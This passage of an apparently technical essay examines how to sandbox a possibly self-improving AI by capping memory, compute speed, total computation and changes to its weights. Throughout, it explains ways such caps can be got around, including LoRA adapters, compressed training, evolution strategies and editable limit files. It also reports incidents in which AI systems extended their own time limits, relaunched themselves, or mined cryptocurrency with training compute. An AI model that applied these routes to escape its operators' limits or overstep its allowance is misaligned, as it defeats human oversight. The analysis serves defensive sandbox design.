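For memory, Byrnes guessed that about a tenth of the cortex stores the sort of knowledge found in a large language model, and that this knowledge would compress to 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold roughly 10 gigabytes. Byrnes later raised the estimate to as much as 100 gigabytes after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The new upper figure exceeds the graphics card's 24 gigabytes, but Byrnes kept the original odds.

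Other people's estimates are much higher. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, though for a different and probably easier standard of human-level AI. One critic argued that learning depends on complicated processes inside synapses, equivalent to about 1,000 FLOP/s per synapse, which would bring the total to 10^17 FLOP/s. Jacob Cannell objected that memory and computation trade off against each other, so compressing the brain's knowledge into a few gigabytes would greatly increase the computation needed to use it. Byrnes doubted this because GPT-3 stores its knowledge compactly and doesn't seem to need more computation than the brain for comparable thinking.

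I would not base a limit on any of these estimates, because they differ by a factor of three thousand and rest on guesses about how the brain works. But if a sandbox operator can't rule out Byrnes's estimate, then a gaming computer might be able to run an AI as capable as John von Neumann, and modest hardware alone doesn't make an ordinary sandbox safe. Its safety depends on the AI not having the right software, and on how much computation the AI would need to find it.

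### Thresholds from a draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed legal limits on training compute. Its draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. For further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10^23.

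The draft also limits each cluster outside monitored facilities to the capacity of 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Such a cluster would have 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s and 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can predict that reliably before training, so they limit compute instead. They set the ban's threshold slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP had so far seemed harmless, and hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed that amount by accident. They call these numbers best guesses. The draft also restricts research on algorithms, because better algorithms would steadily make any fixed threshold less safe.

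These thresholds would make poor limits for a sandbox. They count only computation that changes a model's weights, so an agent could rewrite its scaffold indefinitely without using any of the allowance. The hardware limit is no tighter in practice, because sixteen H100s have enough computing power to test about 2,700 new versions of the coding agent a week.

The draft treaty might also allow someone to train a brain-like AI. Byrnes suggested that such an AI might learn as people do, so training it would take only about twenty times as much compute as running it for a year. At the estimated 10^14 FLOP/s, twenty years comes to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which the treaty would monitor but not ban.

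| Proposal or estimate | Memory | Four-bit weights that would fit | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogliati, "definitely" safe | 64 KiB | 130,000 | Not given |
| Cogliati, "very likely" safe | 2 MiB | 4 million | 10^7 |
| Trazzi and Yampolskiy, suggested storage | 10 MB | 20 million | Below human level |
| Trazzi and Yampolskiy, unsafe above this | 10 GB | 20 billion | Below human level |
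| Byrnes, enough for human-level AI | Up to 100 GB | 200 billion | 10^14 |
| Scher and colleagues, largest unmonitored cluster | 1,280 GB | 2.6 trillion | 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Trazzi and Yampolskiy, upper estimate for the brain | 125 TB | 250 trillion | 10^17 |

### The hardware gap argument

Cogliati argues in *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* that a lower limit can sometimes be more dangerous, so choosing a low number may not be the safe response to this uncertainty. Suppose any AGI needs some minimum amount of hardware, and an ethical AGI, which can reliably choose actions that don't harm others, has its own minimum. An ethical AGI is still an AGI, so its minimum can't be lower. It is probably higher, because someone could take the smallest ethical AGI, remove the part that works out whom its actions would hurt, and be left with a smaller system that is still capable.

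An ethical AGI may need more hardware than a harmful one. If so, lowering the limit into the gap between the two minimums would exclude every ethical AGI while still permitting harmful ones. Cogliati allows that the gap might not exist, for instance if any AGI would work out ethics more or less automatically.

that the hardware needed for an ethical AI falls as researchers learn how to build one. It might be a thousand times the minimum for AGI today and only twice the minimum later, so a ban could buy useful time. Cogliati had meant the least hardware that any technology could ever achieve, which doesn't change, but agreed that knowing how to build an ethical AGI would make things quite different.

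The argument is valid for the odds that an AGI will be harmful once it exists, but a lower limit also makes it less likely that anyone will create one. Suppose that under a high limit there is a 50% chance that someone creates an AGI, and one AGI in ten is ethical. The chance of a harmful AGI is then 45%. If a limit in the gap cuts the chance of an AGI to 30%, and any AGI created under it would be harmful, the chance of a harmful AGI still falls by a third. In this example, the lower limit is worse only if it leaves the chance of creating an AGI above 45%.

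The argument also doesn't specify how wide the gap is, and a narrow one would be easy to miss. As a rough illustration, suppose a memory limit is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude in the table's range. It would land in a gap spanning a factor of two about 3% of the time, and in one spanning a factor of a thousand about a third of the time.

The argument has less force for a sandbox than for a worldwide ban, because the sandbox's operator isn't relying on the AI to be ethical. It still suggests that a developer who shrinks a model to fit under a memory cap should check that the smaller version hasn't lost the original's restraint along with some of its knowledge.

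### What a memory cap guarantees when time is unlimited

Two results from theoretical computer science help show what a memory limit can and can't rule out. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked how simple a program can be and still learn to predict a wide range of sequences. A sequence's complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor guesses each symbol from the ones before it, and it has learned the sequence if its guesses are always right from some point on.

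Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of at least about *n*. For any predictor, one can write a program that runs it and always outputs the opposite of its guess, so the predictor gets every symbol wrong. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so the sequence it outputs is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.

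This probably gives little support for tight memory caps. A program that fits into 64 KiB can't be a very powerful general predictor in this sense, but the sequences that defeat simple predictors are practically impossible to compute, so they are unlikely to matter to an AI in the real world. Legg also showed that a single short program can learn every sequence whose *n*th symbol some program can produce in fewer than 2^*n* steps, for all large enough *n*. Those sequences include almost anything a real computer could generate.

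The short program needs unlimited time and storage because it works by brute force. After seeing *n* symbols, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps each, then predicts using the first one that matches those symbols. For *n* = 50, a single prediction can take about 5 × 10^30 steps, or 1.6 million years at 10^17 steps per second. A small program can therefore be very general, but at this extreme the generality is useless without enormous computation.

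A cap on working memory is also less restrictive than it seems, because a program can recompute results instead of storing them. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) proves that any computation that takes *t* steps on a multitape Turing machine can run in memory proportional to √(*t* log *t*). A multitape Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on several tapes. The best earlier result, from 1975, needed memory proportional to *t*/log *t*. For a computation of 10^12 steps, ignoring constant factors, the new bound is about 6 million symbols and the old one about 25 billion.

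Williams divides the computation into blocks of steps. Each block depends on the results of only a few earlier blocks, which depend on others in turn, so the dependencies form a tree with the final result at the top. Williams computes that result with an algorithm by Cook and Mertz that reuses the same memory from level to level and recomputes earlier blocks whenever it needs them. Storing intermediate results at every level would use up the memory saved.

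Saving memory this way takes far more time. In the example, the tree can be about 158,000 levels high. If every block depended on two others, it could have 2^158,000 nodes, a number with more than 47,000 digits. No physical computer could finish, so the theorem doesn't give a boxed AI a practical way around its memory cap. The theorem also doesn't yet cover ordinary computers, which can jump to any address in memory, unless the order in which a program uses memory is easy to calculate in advance. It reduces only working space, so the program must still be able to read its input, including any weights it starts with.

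Even so, the theorem shows why a memory cap alone can't rule out a long computation. With unlimited time, a cap mostly makes such computations slower, and milder forms of recomputation take far less computation than this extreme one. A total compute budget rules out the ways of saving memory that take too much computation. At 10^17 FLOP, for example, neither Legg's predictor at *n* = 50 nor Williams's simulation of 10^12 steps could come close to finishing.

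### Starting from the model

No general theory gives a safe limit, so an operator can start with what the sandboxed model needs. The memory must hold the model's weights and the text it is working on, and the speed must be enough for the behaviour the operator wants to see. The operator can then compare the amount of computation this speed allows between reviews with the amount self-improvement would require.

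The comparison is easier in tokens. At seven tokens per second, which is fast enough for conversation, a model processes about 4.2 million tokens in a week. Testing one version of the coding agent on a hundred tasks takes about 25 million tokens, so a week's allowance covers only a sixth of a thorough test. With ten tasks per version, the allowance covers tests of nearly two versions. These figures are the same for models with 7 billion and 70 billion weights, but a limit of 10^12 FLOP/s, set for the larger model, would let the smaller one process ten times as many tokens.

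## Restricting processing speed and total computation

Ordinary computers have no setting for operations per second, so an operator can't directly set a ceiling such as 10^12 FLOP/s. The operator can instead limit related quantities, such as processor time, clock frequency, power or data traffic. The software around a language model can also limit tokens, hours and money. However, the number of operations the AI performs may not stay proportional to any of these.

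### What each control bounds

Operating systems can limit processor time. Linux can limit the rate by allowing a group of programs 10 milliseconds of processor time in every 100. It can also limit the total by stopping a program that has used an hour of processor time, but every program that the first one starts gets its own hour. The group quota avoids this problem because new programs share the quota of the program that started them. Neither setting counts work on a GPU, the graphics processor that does most of the arithmetic for large models.

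Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature splits a data-centre chip into as many as seven parts, each with its own cores, cache and share of memory. The A100 chip has a peak speed of 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s, according to *PAPI* (2025), so even one-seventh of it provides about 45 times the intended 10^12 FLOP/s. Operators can also lower a GPU's clock frequency or limit its power. A lower clock frequency slows arithmetic in proportion, at least when arithmetic is the bottleneck. A power limit bounds energy per second, so an AI whose software does more work per joule can compute more under the same limit.

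Limits on tokens and time are common in tests of AI agents. *ReplicationBench* (2025), in which agents try to reproduce astrophysics papers, allows each agent 5 million tokens and six hours, including the time its code takes to run. The token budget covers what the model reads and writes, but not the programs it starts. If a model uses two thousand tokens to write a search program that would run all night, only the time limit will stop it. The amount of work an agent can do in six hours depends on the machine, and at seven tokens per second it would get through about 150,000 tokens. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a compromise for jobs of unpredictable length, in which the agent sets its own time limit up to a fixed ceiling.

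A spending cap on model calls, like a token budget, doesn't count the computation used by programs the agent runs. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can rewrite its own prompts and tools. By default, each run may spend up to $4 on model calls. The agent produced four results beyond the published state of the art in quantum information, at $1.31 to $19.72 per problem. These figures exclude the cost of the processors that ran its search programs. The results also show that a capable model can do a lot on a small budget.

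Policy researchers have proposed building a limit on total computation into the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) divides such a system into a licence that states the allowance, a meter that measures use, and an action that throttles the chip. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a chip that has used up its allowance shuts down or slows severely until someone outside renews the licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that engineers could adapt the counters for operations, memory accesses and power already in Nvidia's H100 chips. A meter that counts only floating-point operations could miss much of the arithmetic in compressed models, many of which store their weights as integers.

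A chip could also restrict the type of computation it runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of firmware that blocks any training spread over more than 16 GPUs. That rule would not prevent training in a sandbox with one GPU. A rule against all training would prevent it without slowing conversation, provided the firmware could recognise training reliably.

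| Control | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Processor-time quota | Time on ordinary processors | Work on a GPU |
| GPU partition | Share of a chip's cores, cache and memory | Total computation in a long run |
| Clock limit | Steps per second | Total computation in a long run |
| Power limit | Energy per second | More operations per joule |
| Bandwidth cap | Data moved per second | Many texts written side by side |
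| Token budget | Text the model reads and writes | Programs the model runs |
| Time limit | Length of a run | Computation per second |
| Limit on copies | Number running at once | Speed of each copy |
| Limit on uses | Number of tasks | Computation per task |

### Throttles inside the chip

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), by Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton, describes controls built into the GPU's circuits, where no software can reach them. The researchers simulated an A100 and either cut one resource at a time to an eighth or made one delay eight times longer. They measured the effect separately on reading a prompt, when the chip can process thousands of tokens together, and on writing, when it produces one token at a time for each text.

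The two kinds of work, reading and writing, responded differently. Shrinking the chip's main shared cache slowed reading by 80% and writing by 3%. Increasing the delay in the same cache slowed writing by 80% and reading by 3%. Lowering the clock speed of the network that connects the chip's parts slowed both, by 87% and 59%.

This matters for a sandbox because training, like reading, processes many tokens together in large matrix multiplications. Ma and Forzani did not simulate training, but the smaller cache would probably slow it considerably while barely affecting conversation. The longer delay would instead slow conversation and leave training at nearly full speed.

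The throttles are too weak to bring an A100 down to 10^12 FLOP/s on their own, though. That requires slowing the chip by a factor of about 300, and an 80% cut slows it only by a factor of five. Most pairs of throttles slow the chip by less than their separate effects would predict, which limits the benefit of combining them. So far, these throttles exist only in simulation.

Ma and Forzani argue that an AI could not program its way around limits on processing speed and total computation, because the software they tested already adapts well to scarce resources. If the AI switched to a simpler model to regain speed, it would become less capable, which is what they want. Their argument doesn't cover gains in algorithmic efficiency, which would let the AI get equally good answers with less computation.

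### Keeping the controls out of the AI's reach

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that wrote and ran its own machine-learning experiments. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reproduces one of these edits, which raised the limit from two hours to four. In another run, the system's code relaunched itself repeatedly, and the number of running processes grew until a person stepped in. The time limit was a line in a file the system could edit, and changing that line was the easiest way to finish the task, which explains the edits without assuming that the system wanted power.

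An agent can also use its compute allowance for something other than its assigned task. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that while Alibaba was training an agent called ROME, the agent used some of the GPU capacity to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside machine. It had not been prompted to do either. The developers first learned of the problem from the cloud provider's firewall, which was outside the agent's environment.

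The Infinity Machine avoids the AI Scientist's mistake by splitting its program in two. The agent may propose changes to its prompts, tools and notes, but it can't write to the "kernel", which holds the scoring programs and the spending caps. The kernel also rejects any change that makes the agent more than 1.5 times as expensive to run. This limit blocked the agent's one attempt to adopt a set of working rules it had written.

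That separation is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. Babcock and colleagues found that every major sandboxing tool they examined had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They also warned that an AI with full control of its hardware could remove its own tripwires. Such an AI could also remove a speed limit.

*GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes using hardware to separate an AI from its hypervisor. A hypervisor is a program that runs other programs, including whole operating systems, inside boundaries it controls. It ordinarily shares processor cores with those programs, and traces of its activity in the shared circuits can reveal how it works. Guillotine would have two sets of cores. The AI's code would run only on "model cores", which would have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor would run on its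 own cores, from which it could pause a model core, read and change its contents, run it one step at a time, or cut its power.

The model cores can't operate a GPU or a network card directly. They write each request to shared memory, and a hypervisor core inspects it and passes it on if it is acceptable. The signals that announce requests have a rate limit, so the AI can't stall the hypervisor by flooding it with them.

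Guillotine doesn't limit how much computation the AI does with the cores and memory it is granted, but an operator could use the hypervisor to impose limits. If the hypervisor paused the model cores for 99 milliseconds out of every 100, they would run at 1% of full speed. Because every GPU request passes through the hypervisor, it could also keep a count of the operations requested, which the AI couldn't alter, and refuse further requests once the count reached a set budget.

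Mickens and colleagues also intend to prevent self-improvement more directly, by having the hypervisor lock the model cores' memory so that the AI can't create new machine code or overwrite existing code. This would stop a program that rewrites itself in machine code, but much of today's agent software is written in Python, which an interpreter reads as text. The hardware treats a new Python script as data, and the interpreter that runs it is already approved. An agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine could therefore keep rewriting its scaffold unless the operator also made the scaffold's files read-only.

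People can also misuse a control, or an AI can persuade them to. Guillotine has six levels of isolation, from normal operation to destroying the data centre, and seven administrators. Five administrators must agree to loosen the isolation, but three can tighten it. If the hypervisor and the administrators' console lose contact, the machine powers down. An operator could apply the same voting rule to requests for a higher compute limit.

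Mickens and colleagues' design needs new processors, and they present no prototype or measurements. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) build a narrower system on existing technology. It runs an agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines that the hardware isolates from each other, so an agent that takes over its own machine still can't change the rules for files and network access. The host computer still allocates processor time, so a compute limit would depend on the host.

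### One model under two caps

Two speed limits can act very differently. In this example, the imaginary model with 70 billion weights is now compressed to one byte per weight, and the sandbox allows 70 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 10^12 FLOP/s. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) reports that a modern desktop or server processor manages about 10^12 FLOP/s and 50 gigabytes per second. An operator can therefore get close to both caps by leaving the GPU out of the machine, a restriction that software cannot undo.

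Reading the 70 gigabytes of weights takes one second, so a single stream of text grows by one token per second. Other streams can share each reading, but the FLOP/s cap limits their combined output to about seven tokens per second.

| Streams | Tokens per second in each | Tokens per second in total | Cap that binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Bandwidth |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | Both, nearly |
| 70 | 0.1 | 7 | FLOP/s |

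The bandwidth cap slows each train of thought, while the FLOP/s cap limits the total computation per second across all of them. Without the FLOP/s cap, an AI could try a hundred approaches to a problem in parallel without slowing any of them.

Long texts narrow the gap, though the effect is negligible for short ones. A model keeps intermediate results for every token of its text, and streams can't share these results as they share the weights. In a model with the layout of Meta's Llama 3 70B, the results take up about a third of a megabyte per token. At 100,000 tokens, each stream adds 33 gigabytes to the data read in every round. With seven such streams, a round requires reading about 300 gigabytes, and total output falls from seven tokens per second to 1.6.

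Better software can also recover some of the speed lost to a bandwidth cap, and *SLIM* (2026) describes two established methods. Quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits, would double the example's speed to two tokens per second at four bits per weight. In speculative decoding, a quick method guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one reading of the weights. If four out of five guesses are right, a single stream gains four tokens per reading instead of one. The FLOP/s cap still holds, because the model must also do the arithmetic for wrong guesses.

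For the same reason, an operator shouldn't assume that a model's observed speed is its maximum. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of 7 to 8 billion weights generating one text at a time. They used about 81% of the memory bandwidth on Nvidia's small L4 chip but only 27% on the much faster H100, which was mostly waiting for the CPU to issue instructions. An AI that removed this delay could generate text almost four times as fast on the H100 without changing any hardware settings.

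### What the same cap does to training

The following times assume six operations per weight per training token, and that each job gets the whole 10^12 FLOP/s.

| Job | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a 500-token note | 7 × 10^13 | 70 seconds |
| Retraining the 70-billion-weight model on 10,000 tokens | 4.2 × 10^15 | 70 minutes |
| Retraining it on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^18 | 49 days |
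| Training a new 1-billion-weight model on 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^20 | 3.8 years |
| Training a new 70-billion-weight model on 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10^23 | 19,000 years |

Under the cap, the AI cannot in practice train a successor of its own size. Even a model with one-seventieth as many weights would take almost four years to train, and people will have replaced the sandbox long before then. The smaller model would also probably be much less capable than the AI that trained it.

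Retraining on 10 million tokens takes only 49 days, so preventing it also requires a total computation budget or a fixed end date. If the operator ends the run after thirty days, the machine can retrain the model on about 6 million tokens, but only if the AI stops talking for the whole month. If the AI used half the computation for training, it would get through 3 million tokens and talk at half speed.

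These times can also be shorter. Adjusting only a small set of added weights, as SEAL did, skips about a third of the arithmetic and cuts the 49 days to 32. If the sandbox also contains a model with a billion weights, retraining that model on 10 million tokens takes 17 hours. A method that needed a tenth as much data would cut the four-year job to less than five months.

The cap does little against the first two jobs in the table. Writing a note takes about a minute, and making a small correction to the weights takes just over an hour. Slowing the machine another hundredfold would stretch the correction to five days, but the model would then write only one token every fourteen seconds. Speed limits work best against improvements that need a lot of computation. For the others, an operator has to control what the AI can save.

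### Rationing uses

Turchin suggests limiting how often people use a powerful AI. He argues that many important problems need only a finite number of answers. If an AI answers 1,000 questions and each answer carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster, the chance that none causes a disaster is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. Precautions that would be far too weak for a billion uses might therefore be good enough for 1,000. People could get more from these limited uses by asking the AI to write a simpler, specialised program, which they could then run as often as they liked.

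Every copy's uses count toward the total limit. Ten copies that answer 1,000 questions each make 10,000 uses, which lowers the chance of no disaster to 37%. Each use also needs its own limit, because a single question could otherwise occupy the machine for a year. Turchin proposes limiting the time, energy and calculations an AI may spend on a problem, with an alarm if it exceeds those limits.

The 90% figure assumes that the risk is the same for every use and that the uses are independent. An AI that keeps notes or learns about its operators may become more dangerous with use. Suppose the risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and grows by half a percent with each use. By the thousandth use it is about 1 in 70, and the chance that all 1,000 uses are safe is only about 5%. The assumption fits even less well for an AI that deliberately waits for a good opportunity, because people can learn almost nothing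 from hundreds of harmless answers about what it will do when that opportunity comes.

Dependence between uses can also work in the operator's favour. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI is a dangerous type, with a 1% risk of disaster per use, and otherwise it is harmless. The average risk for the first use is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a disaster over 1,000 uses is about 1%, compared with about 10% if the uses were independent. Rationing hardly helps here, because a dangerous AI would probably cause a disaster within the first few hundred uses, so safety depends on whether people were right to start it.

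Nobody knows the risk per use, and it takes many safe uses to show that it is low. If 1,000 uses pass without a disaster, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk is about 3 in 1,000, thirty times the 1 in 10,000 in Turchin's example. Lowering the bound to that figure would take about 30,000 uses without a disaster, far more than the ration allows.

Turchin notes a related objection from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned against multiplying many small probabilities. An AI that can defeat one safeguard may well be able to defeat the rest, so four safeguards that each fail one time in ten may all fail more often than once in 10,000 times, the rate if their failures were independent. Turchin accepts that no number of uses is small enough to be safe with a sufficiently intelligent AI, so he would lower the AI's intelligence as well as the number of uses.

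### Delays that grow with the decision

Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose slowing an AI at the moments when a person would be slow. People need up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image, so the AI would have to wait too. For choices, they suggest a rule like Hick's law, a finding from psychology that people take longer to decide when they have more options. The law is usually written as

*T* = *a* + *bH*

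where *T* is the time a decision takes, *a* and *b* are constants, and *H* is the entropy of the choice, which measures uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit, and every doubling of the options adds another.

The rule is easy to apply to a language model, which calculates a probability for every possible next token. A program outside the model could compute the entropy of these probabilities and delay the token accordingly. The AI would gain little by splitting a large decision into small ones, because the entropies of the steps sum to the entropy of the whole, and each step adds another *a* to the delay.

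But delays on this scale are far too short. A choice among a million equally likely designs has an entropy of about 20 bits, so if *b* is 0.15 seconds per bit, it takes only three seconds longer. Entropy also measures how uncertain a choice is, not how difficult or important it is. Casual conversation can continue in many acceptable ways, while the next token of a computer program is often nearly certain. The rule would therefore tend to slow conversation more than programming, which is the opposite of what the operator wants.

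A delay before the AI answers must also pause its processor, because otherwise the AI gets more time to think. Trazzi and Yampolskiy want to slow memory access and computation as well, which would help with this. But they concede that the brain's speed at retrieving information is difficult to estimate, so they can't say how slow the AI's memory access should be.

Delays make more sense when they depend on what a decision changes. Turchin lists delayed output among his precautions, partly to give operators time to think before acting on the output. Operators could also delay changes to the AI's own software. If every change to the scaffold took effect only after a day, the AI could go through at most seven versions in a week, even if it learned to test them with very little compute.

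## Restricting working memory, stored notes and changes to the model

Some improvements, such as notes and small changes to the weights, take too little compute for a speed limit to slow them. To prevent these, an operator has to restrict what the AI can change and what it can keep.

### Making the weights read-only

Turchin suggests putting the most important part of an AI's program in read-only memory (ROM), so that the machine can't alter it. For a neural network, this means hard-coding the trained weights. He also recommends a Harvard architecture, which keeps programs and data in physically separate memories. Most computers have a von Neumann architecture, in which programs and data share one memory, so a program can in principle read and rewrite its own code. Turchin thinks a determined AI might still find a way to move data between the two memories of a Harvard machine, but only slowly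 and visibly.

The distinction between program and data works poorly for language models. The software that runs a model treats its weights as data, just as a photo viewer treats a photograph. A Harvard machine that protected only its program memory would leave the weights writable, so the operator has to put them in protected memory deliberately. The Guillotine hypervisor has a similar gap, because its lock on new machine code doesn't cover weights. But Mickens and colleagues also let the hypervisor set watchpoints, which report when a program accesses a chosen part of memory. An operator could put watchpoints on the weights, though weights in a GPU's own memory would need separate protection.

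A read-only disk doesn't prevent changes to the model either, because the machine has to copy the weights into working memory to use them, and software can change the copy. Restarting from the disk restores the original weights, so the disk only limits how long a change lasts. An operator can detect changes by computing the copy's checksum, a short number that depends on every bit of the weights, and comparing it with the original's. Turchin includes this kind of check among his alarms.

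Even complete write protection doesn't rule out retraining, because an AI can add new weights while leaving the old ones unchanged. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes the usual method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model's weights form large tables of numbers. For a table with *m* rows and *n* columns, LoRA trains two narrow tables, one with *m* rows and one with *n*, each with *r* columns. Their product is a full-sized correction, which the software adds to the original table's effect. This reduces the number of trained weights from *mn* to *r*(*m* + *n*). For a table with 8,192 rows and columns and *r* = 16, the number falls from about 67 million to 262,144, a factor of 256.

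These added weights are called an adapter. If every table in the imaginary model shrank by the same factor, its adapter would have about 270 million weights and take up roughly half a gigabyte. If the AI trained an adapter, a checksum of the original weights would not change, so the operator also has to stop the software from loading adapters.

### A model built into a chip

In February 2026, the Canadian company Taalas announced the HC1, a chip with the 8 billion weights of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) reports that it generates about 17,000 tokens per second. The chip can't run any other model, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. Software therefore can't overwrite the original weights, and an AI that trained a successor would have to run it on other hardware.

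The chip isn't completely fixed, though. Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* says users can still set the size of the context window (how much text the model can consider at once) and add LoRA adapters. According to kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, the chip's writable memory holds the adapters' weights and the intermediate results for the current text. In a sandbox, the operator would have to block the adapters separately.

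Speed is a bigger problem. Testing one version of the SICA coding agent takes 25 million tokens. At 17,000 tokens per second, that would take about 25 minutes, so some 400 versions could be tested in a week. A week at seven tokens per second would cover only a sixth of one test. A hard-wired chip protects the weights, but its speed makes the scaffold much easier to improve, so it also needs a strict limit on tokens.

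Llama 3.1 8B is probably too weak to make good use of this speed. But Taalas planned to put a frontier model on its second generation of chips, and AMD, which bought the company in November 2026, intends to add the technology to its own AI accelerators, according to Park Ji-eun of the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). Operators may soon be able to buy a much stronger model in this form. They would have to accept its faults for a while, because Taalas needs about two months to turn a new model into hardware.

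### A memory cap that blocks ordinary training

An operator who can't make the weights read-only might hope to prevent training by limiting working memory. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the imaginary model takes up 140 gigabytes, and training it needs far more. Training usually uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. The program then applies these changes with an optimiser, most often Adam.

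Training with Adam commonly takes 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its calculated change, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and four for each of the two running averages that Adam keeps. For 70 billion weights, that is 1,120 gigabytes, not counting the intermediate results that backpropagation needs. A cap of 200 gigabytes therefore lets the model run but blocks this kind of training, provided the cap also covers the disk. Otherwise, training software can keep Adam's running averages on disk and fetch them in pieces.

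The cap restricts what the model can do. At a third of a megabyte of intermediate results per token, the 60 gigabytes left over hold about 180,000 tokens of text. A cap of 150 gigabytes would leave room for about 30,000 tokens, and one of 141 gigabytes for about 3,000, which is too little for most programming tasks. Trazzi and Yampolskiy want to limit working memory so that an AI processes information at a human rate. They mention the psychologist George Miller's finding that people hold about seven items in mind, but a model that could take in only seven words at a time would give an observer almost no behaviour to study.

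LoRA also easily removes most of the gap between 140 and 1,120 gigabytes. It leaves the original weights frozen, so Adam needs its 16 bytes per weight only for the adapter's 270 million weights, or about 4.4 gigabytes. The total is about 144 gigabytes, which leaves 56 for intermediate results. If those don't fit, the program can recompute some of them instead of storing them.

An AI can free much more memory by compressing the weights first. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, a 2026 survey of memory-saving training methods, describes QLoRA, which trains adapters on top of a frozen model stored at four bits per weight. The imaginary model would then take up 35 gigabytes, or about 39 with the adapter and the values Adam stores. Side tuning, which the survey also covers, needs much less memory for intermediate results because it avoids backpropagation through the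 large model.

*LiftQuant* (2026), for example, describes a training procedure that adjusts a 70-billion-weight model on a single 80-gigabyte chip while the weights stay compressed. It changes only scaling factors and a few other numbers, to recover quality lost in compression rather than to teach the model anything new. The procedure uses 4,096 texts of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. At 10^12 FLOP/s, one pass through them would take about 54 days, so a speed limit delays this job much more than the memory cap does.

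Compression also makes room for a second model. If the AI could shrink its own weights to 35 gigabytes under a 200-gigabyte cap, it could use the remaining 165 to train a new model of almost 10 billion weights with ordinary Adam, with a little left for intermediate results. An operator should therefore base the cap on the smallest form in which the AI can run, not the form it arrived in. Fitting a job under a cap doesn't take much ingenuity, because *AutoQRA* (2026) describes a program that searches for the best combination of compression and adapter size within a given memory budget.

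### Training with the memory of inference

Some methods can change all of a model's weights using little more memory than running the model takes. An early one for language models was *MeZO* (Malladi et al., 2023), which nudges all the weights in a random direction, measures how the model's performance changes, and adjusts the weights accordingly, without backpropagation. It saved a lot of memory but didn't outperform other methods. A 2026 survey, *Evolution of Optimization Methods*, describes a class of methods designed to match the memory use of inference.

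Evolution strategies extend the idea to many random nudges at once. The training program adds a pattern of random noise to the weights, gives the altered model some tasks and records its score. After trying many patterns, it moves the weights towards those that scored well and away from those that scored badly. In Qiu, Gan and colleagues' *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), each update is

*θ* ← *θ* + (*α*/*N*) Σ *Z*ᵢ*ε*ᵢ

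where *θ* stands for the weights, *N* is the number of altered models, *ε*ᵢ is the noise in the *i*th one, *Z*ᵢ is its score relative to the average, and *α* sets the size of the step.

A pattern of noise has as many numbers as the model has weights, so storing the pattern would double the memory needed. Qiu and colleagues store only its seed, a short number that a random-number generator can use to reproduce the whole pattern. The program adds the noise one layer at a time, then regenerates and subtracts it after the test. Besides the model itself, the program needs space only for one layer's noise, which is less than 2 gigabytes for the imaginary model if it has 80 layers. The program can free this space before the model starts writing.

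The results so far cover models with half a billion to 27 billion weights. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the largest of these models to carry out tasks on websites, in *Agentic ESOpt*.

| Source | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle | 0.1% | 14.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Countdown | 31.2% | 66.8% |
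| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Countdown | 8.1% | 61.2% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7, 14 billion | AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 13% | 30% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7, 14 billion | AIME 2025 | 7% | 33% |
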